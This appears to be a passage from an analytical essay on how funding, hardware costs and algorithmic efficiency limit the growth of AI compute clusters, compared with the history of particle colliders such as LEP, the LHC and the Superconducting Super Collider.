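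A lower credit rating is one thing that could limit funding, because it raises interest costs and many funds can hold only bonds above a certain grade. Oracle is the closest to falling below that grade. FactSet (2026) reported in July that S&P had cut Oracle to the lowest investment-grade rating, one notch below Moody's rating of Baa2. On 30 October, S&P lowered its outlook on Meta from stable to negative, citing negative cash flow and uncertainty about capital expenditure. S&P expects all six companies it follows to have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and does not expect a recovery until 2029.

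The evidence so far suggests that only some borrowers face a shortage of capital. Highly rated technology companies pay only a little more interest than the US government, and the gap is close to its smallest since 2000. However, the government's borrowing costs have risen to their highest since 2007. The yield on bonds from CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, has reached 15%. Bank of America still thinks there is plenty of capital for highly rated companies and for projects that a supplier guarantees.

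A funding shortage would therefore affect AI developers and small cloud companies first. Some could still rent compute from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, but a few rich companies would then control more of the largest sites.

### Spending compared with revenue

OpenAI is a useful test of demand because nearly all its revenue comes from AI. Fortune reported in December 2026 that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The Next Web reported that in the third quarter OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

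At $38 billion per gigawatt, one year's spending of $800 billion would buy about 21 GW of AI data centres. Covering the cost of owning and running them would take roughly $180 billion a year in revenue, at Epoch AI's rate of $8.5 billion per gigawatt. That is more than three times OpenAI's annualised revenue. The true figure is lower because some of the $800 billion goes to other things, but spending in 2027 would add to it.

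Cloud companies have much larger revenues, which are growing quickly. Amazon's cloud business took in $46.0 billion in the third quarter, 39% more than a year earlier. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% to $30.7 billion, and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The two businesses' combined quarterly revenue was about $29 billion higher than a year earlier, while their parent companies' capital expenditure for the quarter was $127 billion.

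Not all of this cloud revenue comes from AI, and some of it depends on investors' money. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest customers for AI computing, and FactSet lists reliance on them as a risk for the whole group. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI and sells it computing. Some of the cloud companies' sales may therefore be paid for with money that they or other investors put into AI developers. Adding OpenAI's revenue to the cloud companies' revenue would also count some money twice, once when users pay OpenAI and again when OpenAI pays for its servers.

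The market research firm Gartner estimates that data centres would have to bring in a total of $8.5 trillion by the end of the decade to be worth what they cost. It expects businesses and consumers to spend no more than $3.6 trillion on AI by then.

### How much further spending could go

The companies have already passed national projects such as Apollo, which once seemed to set the upper limit on spending. Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4% of GDP, or $122 billion a year in today's economy, and NASA's peak during Apollo at 0.8%, or $244 billion. Amazon plans to spend about 90% of the NASA figure in 2026. The five companies' combined spending is more than three times NASA's peak, or about 2.6% of US GDP, although some of it goes to sites in other countries.

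A government could put most of the country's chips into one project, which these companies cannot do. Berg and Ho calculated that three years of Apollo-level spending could support a training run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's by the end of 2027. It would use the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and draw 7.4 GW. They thought that combining existing resources would by itself multiply the compute of the largest project by four or five. Their estimate assumes political support, so it doesn't address whether Congress would approve the spending.

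Money alone should not stop single sites from growing over the next few years. The 9 GW cluster that Pilz and colleagues projected for 2030 would cost about $285 billion, including buildings. Spread over three years, that is $95 billion a year, less than half of Amazon's capital expenditure in 2026. One company could pay for it without increasing its total budget if it were willing to put that much of its new capacity in one place. Lenders might object to so much risk at one site, and the company would need to find the electricity.

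Time is another constraint. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long it takes to bring more compute into use at different levels of investment:

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
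| Expand an existing chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build new chip factories | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in scale all at once. They would rather pay for a smaller step, see how well the resulting products sell, and then decide on the next one. As the steps get larger, they have to wait longer for that evidence, by about a year for each tenfold increase. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that figure was growing 2.2-fold a year. This trend would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but including the longer waits moved Epoch's estimate to about 2035.

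Companies have sometimes built faster than this. Epoch expected Meta's Hyperion site to pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, but the current plan is for 1.6 GW in 2028. Companies have also committed money to new sites before earlier ones have earned back their cost, which weakens the assumption that investors wait for returns before funding the next site. New chip factories would be harder to speed up, and no company has yet tested how quickly investors would fund a $300 billion step.

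Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, considers what happens if funding stops growing. The compute of the largest training systems was rising 3.55-fold a year because chips gave 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year and developers spent more. At that pace, a leading system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov called borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which could happen only if AI had become a huge commercial success. Without further increases in spending, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year. Nesov expected compute to rise 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and at the slower rate, another 2,000-fold rise would take until about 2050.

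Nesov's estimate for 2026, $22–28 billion for the Abilene site in Texas, was close to the $31 billion that Epoch AI's figures for late November imply. But the largest site planned for 2028, Fairwater Wisconsin, would cost $86 billion, well short of Nesov's $140 billion. Spending on the largest site may therefore slow earlier than Nesov thought, even while total spending keeps rising.

In the comments on Nesov's article, one reader pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins could shrink, making data centres 30–60% cheaper. Nesov replied that even the largest possible saving would shorten the 22-year wait by less than three years. Another reader expected 1.56-fold growth a year after the slowdown, because chip factories would keep expanding and competition would push prices down. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. Both sides expect growth to fall sharply once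 budgets level off, but they disagree about how long the slow period would last.

### Will the returns justify more spending?

The best evidence for further investment is that customers are using new capacity almost as soon as it opens. Amazon's cloud business had $578 billion in unfilled orders at the end of September, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects the cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to pass $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Its revenue is now running at $184 billion a year, and would reach $1 trillion in five years at 40% annual growth or in ten years at about 18%. Jassy says Amazon can afford the investment and will spend significantly more in 2027.

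Profits are rising along with sales. The cloud business earned $17.8 billion in operating income in the third quarter, up from $11.4 billion a year earlier. These profits do not yet reflect the full cost of recent construction, because companies deduct a site's cost from their profits over several years. At Meta, which mostly uses its data centres for its own products, the operating margin has already fallen from 40% to 20%, because costs rose 68% while revenue rose 26% (Meta, 2026).

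A more ambitious argument is that AI will make the whole economy grow faster. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) used current investment to infer how much growth would justify it. Their scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030, with AI making up 8% to 39% of the economy. That range is too wide to give much guidance on how much to build. The method also assumes that investors have judged the opportunity reasonably well, which sceptics dispute.

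Sceptics can point to 19th-century railways and 1990s telephone networks, which investors built faster than paying customers appeared. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that planned US construction of AI data centres would average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than any of the country's canal, railway, electricity, motorway or telecommunications booms. Railway tracks and optical fibres stayed useful for decades after their first owners lost money, whereas AI chips may last only a few years. If the chips last three years, owning and running the 21 GW of capacity that $800 billion can buy would cost about $270 billion a year instead of $180 billion.

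Competition could also keep returns low even if AI is very useful. Mark Zandi, Moody's chief economist, sees free models with downloadable weights slowly reducing AI companies' profits. A developer that has to cut its prices may serve more users without earning enough to pay for its compute. Customers would then get much of the benefit, and investors could lose money on a technology that raised productivity throughout the economy.

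In *Financing the AI boom*, published in January 2026, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, judged the risks to the financial system moderate but said the boom could last only if AI companies met high expectations for their earnings. S&P's forecast similarly depends on revenue growth speeding up in 2028, just as growth in capital expenditure slows.

If revenue fell short, spending would probably continue at first. Companies have already signed leases and ordered chips for years ahead, so they would first cut dividends, sell more shares and delay sites where construction has not begun. The largest companies could keep spending for some time using cash from their older businesses. OpenAI has no comparable business, and several of the sites described above depend on its ability to pay rent.

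## Colliders and AI clusters compared

Leading colliders and AI clusters both became more expensive because cheaper technology alone could not sustain their growth. The LHC cost about ten times as much as CERN's Proton Synchrotron, even though each unit of collision energy had become far cheaper. AI clusters have followed the same pattern over years instead of decades.

### How much growth depends on spending

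The performance of leading clusters has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If performance per dollar rises 1.37-fold a year, higher spending has to supply the rest:

$$\frac{2.5}{1.37} \approx 1.8.$$

If developers froze the budget for each new cluster, performance would grow only 1.37-fold a year, doubling every $\ln 2/\ln 1.37 \approx 2.2$ years instead of every nine months.

The figure of 1.37 lies between two estimates. The growth rates that Pilz and colleagues found for 2019–25 imply about 1.3, or a doubling every 2.5 years. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 1.49-fold a year since 2023 (range 1.36 to 1.66), or a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch's estimate covers only the chips, at their theoretical peak speed, and prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved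 to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If spending froze between two chip generations, growth could therefore almost stop for a year or more.

Over a longer period, though, AI hardware would still improve much faster than colliders did. The cost per unit of collision energy halved about every six and a half years between 1959 and 2008, and part of that saving came from building larger machines, which a frozen budget would have ruled out. A cost ceiling would sharply slow the growth of AI clusters, but probably wouldn't bring it nearly to a halt, as happened with collider energy after 1987.

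AI developers also have more room than physicists to scale up without building a new machine. The LHC already runs close to its design energy, whereas the largest training runs up to 2025 needed only about a tenth of the performance of the largest company-owned clusters. A developer could increase its training compute by using more of an existing cluster or renting chips from other companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

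Longer training runs provide less slack. Pilz and colleagues report that the duration of the largest runs grew 1.4-fold a year. At that rate they would last 16 months by 2030, which is too long to be worthwhile because a developer that started later could use better chips and methods.

### Building, paying and rebuilding

The prospect of revenue is a strong reason to expect AI clusters to have a higher cost ceiling than colliders. But investors can change their minds quickly, whereas CERN's treaty kept member states contributing through the LHC's cost overrun. AI spending could therefore rise further than collider spending but also fall faster.

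Companies can start using an AI site before they finish it. Amazon's New Carlisle site had the equivalent of 300,000 H100 chips in June 2025 and 690,000 in March 2026, according to Epoch AI. The Superconducting Super Collider, by contrast, had 15 miles of tunnel but never produced a collision. Because each AI building is useful without the next, investors can approve a large site in steps, limit their losses if demand is lower than expected, and stop expanding more easily.

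Owners can also find new uses for a cluster. xAI opened Colossus 1 to train its own models, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the site's user. Chips that no longer suit the largest training runs can still run models for customers. CERN reused LEP's tunnel for the LHC, but it first had to remove LEP and spend years building the new collider.

AI clusters are also much faster to build. A gigawatt-scale site takes about 2.1 years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, while the LHC took 15 years from approval to its first collisions. The comparison slightly favors AI because Epoch AI counts from the start of land clearing or construction, after the company has found the site. Even so, an AI project can finish within one government term or investment cycle, whereas the Super Collider needed support from several Congresses and lost it partway through.

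Faster construction also means that AI clusters would reach any cost ceiling sooner. At the recent pace, the cost of the largest AI site would rise tenfold in under three years, while collider costs took half a century to rise that much. Physicists and governments had decades to anticipate the problem, but AI companies might have only one or two rounds of construction.

Competition makes AI growth less fragile, because if one company stopped building, others could continue. Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each held the record for compute at a single site at some point between August 2024 and July 2026. By contrast, after the United States cancelled the Super Collider, further energy records depended on CERN alone. However, the five companies sell to many of the same customers and raise money in the same markets, so a fall in demand could affect them all at once.

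Competition also splits the money among several sites, so it may keep the largest one smaller than it could be, even if it raises total AI spending. The five largest sites in late November 2026 had cost about $167 billion in total. At the same price per gigawatt, that money could have built one shared site with 4.4 GW of IT power, three and a half times as much as Colossus 2. Particle physicists, by contrast, have pooled their money in a single leading machine.

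The short life of chips makes AI clusters look worse next to colliders. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its 2016 P100 did at launch, after inflation, but delivers about 200 times the performance, or roughly 37 times the performance per dollar. If performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.37 to 1.49 a year, a company could match today's cluster in five years for a fifth to a seventh of the hardware price. LEP's tunnel, by contrast, opened in 1989 and should still hold a working collider in 2041.

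An AI company therefore has to keep spending just to maintain its position. If all funding for new colliders stopped, the LHC would still hold the energy record, but without new chips the world's AI compute would eventually shrink. Land, buildings and electrical works, which make up about a third of a site's cost, age more slowly and can serve several generations of equipment, as CERN's tunnel has.

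### Training one model at several sites

A collider has to bring all the energy of a collision to one point, so several small rings can't replace a large one. A training run is easier to divide because it consists of separate calculations whose results have to be combined.

In the simplest method, each site holds a copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step, the sites exchange their proposed changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and average them. If two sites exchange changes to $N$ parameters, each stored in $b$ bytes, over a link that carries $B$ bits per second in each direction, the exchange takes

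$$t = \frac{8Nb}{B}.$$

For example, if a model had a trillion parameters, exchanging a two-byte change for each one would take 16 seconds over a link that carries a trillion bits per second. If the calculations for a step took only a few seconds, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. The developer could pay for a faster link, compress the changes or exchange them less often. Exchanging them every 100 steps would cut the average delay to 0.16 seconds per step, but the copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, which can make training less effective.

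Distance matters much less. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so they cross 1,000 km in five thousandths of a second. The main cost is the link's capacity.

Some kinds of training need even less communication. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Separate sites can generate these attempts as long as they receive an updated copy of the model from time to time. Sending the trillion-parameter model once an hour would take about 4.4 billion bits per second, less than 1% of the link's capacity.

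There is limited evidence that training across several sites works for the largest models. Pilz and colleagues mention reports that Google trained Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way. Epoch AI says that clusters spanning several campuses are uncommon and that companies have demonstrated them only below the largest scale. Both accounts can be true if Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5 used much less compute than the largest sites now provide. Neither account shows that multiple gigawatt-scale sites can work together efficiently.

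In late 2025, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* predicted that most companies would keep training at single sites for another two years. A single site needs only one set of permits and has fewer connections that can fail. Training across several sites lets a company draw spare electricity from more than one place, which would matter more if no single location could supply enough.

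If training across sites becomes routine, a developer's total compute, rather than the cost of a single facility, will limit the size of a model. Several owners, power companies and lenders could share the cost of that compute. Physicists can also share the cost of a collider, but they still have to build it as a single machine.

### Thresholds and gradual improvement

LEP missed the Higgs boson because its energy was about 3% too low. By contrast, a training run with 3% less compute than planned would produce only a slightly worse model.

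Developers can measure this with pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be at that stage. Loss typically falls smoothly with training compute $C$, following a curve of the form

$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-\alpha},$$

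where $L_\infty$ is the lowest loss the method could reach and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to smaller runs. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the loss above that minimum. The next tenfold increase would remove 11% of what remained.

This curve supports continued investment because a developer that can afford only half the planned compute still gets a useful model, so funding does not have to be all or nothing. It also weakens the case for investment because each further improvement takes a larger increase in compute, and the curve does not guarantee a particular discovery from the next cluster, whereas physicists had such a guarantee for the LHC.

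Smooth progress in a model can still produce sudden changes in what it can do. Suppose a task has 500 steps, the model completes each one with probability $p$, and any error ruins the result. The chance of success is $p^{500}$, which is under 1% at 99% reliability per step and about 61% at 99.9%. Real agents can correct some of their errors, so the change may be less abrupt, but a small gain in reliability could still make a product much more valuable. A customer might then see something like a threshold, although the developer could not predict where it would be as precisely as physicists can calculate the energy needed to make a known particle.

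Changes in method can also alter the pace of AI progress. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, rose by 14 points a year after that release, while models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. An important part of recent progress therefore came from using compute differently, as well as from using more of it.

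### Doing more with the same compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Halving that compute has the same effect on training as doubling every chip's performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. By their figures, hardware improving at its historical rate became about 11 times more efficient over the same period. Multiplied together, the two gains would cut the cost of the same result almost 500-fold.

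Such estimates depend heavily on the target. An easy target makes algorithms look less important, because older methods can also reach it with modestly more compute. An older method might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, or might never reach it. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the choice of target could change the estimated pace of progress by a factor of about ten.

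Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reduced the dependence on any one test by placing many models and tests on a common scale. Their model predicts the score of model $m$ on test $b$ as

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the test's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The scale makes it possible to compare how much compute equally capable models needed at different dates. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, somewhat faster than earlier research had suggested.

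Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper hardware therefore accounts for roughly 1.4-fold growth a year.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share on a logarithmic scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher spending | 3.5-fold | 37% |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 10% |
| Better algorithms | 6-fold | 53% |
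| Together | 30-fold | 100% |

If spending on each training run stopped growing and everything else continued as before, effective compute would still grow about 8.6-fold a year, which is 63% of the previous pace on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms improved only threefold a year, it would grow about 4.3-fold a year, or 54% of the previous pace. A spending ceiling would considerably slow the growth of effective compute, but much less than it would slow the growth of clusters.

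New accelerator methods also lowered the cost of reaching higher energies, but physicists usually had to build a new machine to use them. CERN's conversion of the Super Proton Synchrotron into a collider was a rare exception. An AI developer can often run a better training method on chips it already owns, so the benefit can spread quickly through existing clusters. This difference is probably the most important reason to doubt that a spending limit would stop AI progress.

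Anthropic's recent training runs are evidence of this. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, says that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some of the most capable models available. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. A model that kept to Epoch's trend of fivefold annual growth would have taken about 25 × 10²⁶ by mid-2026.

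At 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a day. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the site's annual costs, that time would cost about $30 million. A real run would use fewer chips for longer and might use them less efficiently, but it would still cost a tiny fraction of the site's $47 billion.

The figure is limited evidence because Anthropic has not published the compute for each model, and "most" leaves room for larger runs. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forecaster Vladimir Nesov suggested that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. According to backslashN, the total includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more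 efficiently than its competitors, though he cannot see their data.

Cheaper methods have not reduced Anthropic's total demand for compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The final training runs of models below 10²⁶ operations must account for less than half of this spending, with the rest going to other uses such as serving customers and research.

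Prices for using AI show a similar pattern. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score on various tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but much of the progress at the highest scores depended on more expensive models. Rescher described something similar in science, where old results become cheap to reproduce while new ones stay expensive. AI differs in that a cheaper version of last year's model is still a valuable product.

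### Does finding better algorithms need more compute?

The 8.6-fold estimate assumes that researchers would keep finding better algorithms at the same rate after spending stopped growing. But testing new ideas often takes a lot of compute. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he thinks algorithms have driven most recent progress.

Some methods also work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ operations and 4-fold at 10²⁵. If developers stopped increasing the size of their runs, they would lose some of the gains from such methods. Davidson thinks the effect on current estimates is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months and the size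 of their runs changes little in that time. He has no company data to confirm this. The effect would be larger for estimates that compare models several years apart.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show how compute can limit research:

$$\text{pace of software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

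Labour includes work by both people and AI. Doubling it with the same compute would raise the pace by 46%, and doubling compute with the same labour would raise it by 37%. To double the pace through labour alone, a company would need about 3.5 times as much. The exponents are uncertain, but it is plausible that adding labour alone has diminishing returns, because researchers with too few chips have to leave ideas untested.

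Tadepalli was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI had caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that more productive researchers would have led the company to buy more research compute, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

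The formula suggests that if research spending were frozen and labour stayed the same, hardware that improved 1.4-fold a year would speed up software progress by about 16% a year. If the budget instead grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's total compute spending has, the pace would more than double each year. A freeze would therefore not immediately stop algorithmic progress, but progress would accelerate much less. If good ideas also became harder to find, progress could slow.

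AI systems that do research would not remove this limit, because they need chips to run, though better software can run more of them on the same chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying compute grew only 2.6-fold. A company with a fixed budget could therefore keep adding AI researchers faster than chips, but it would still have to divide the chips between the researchers and their experiments.
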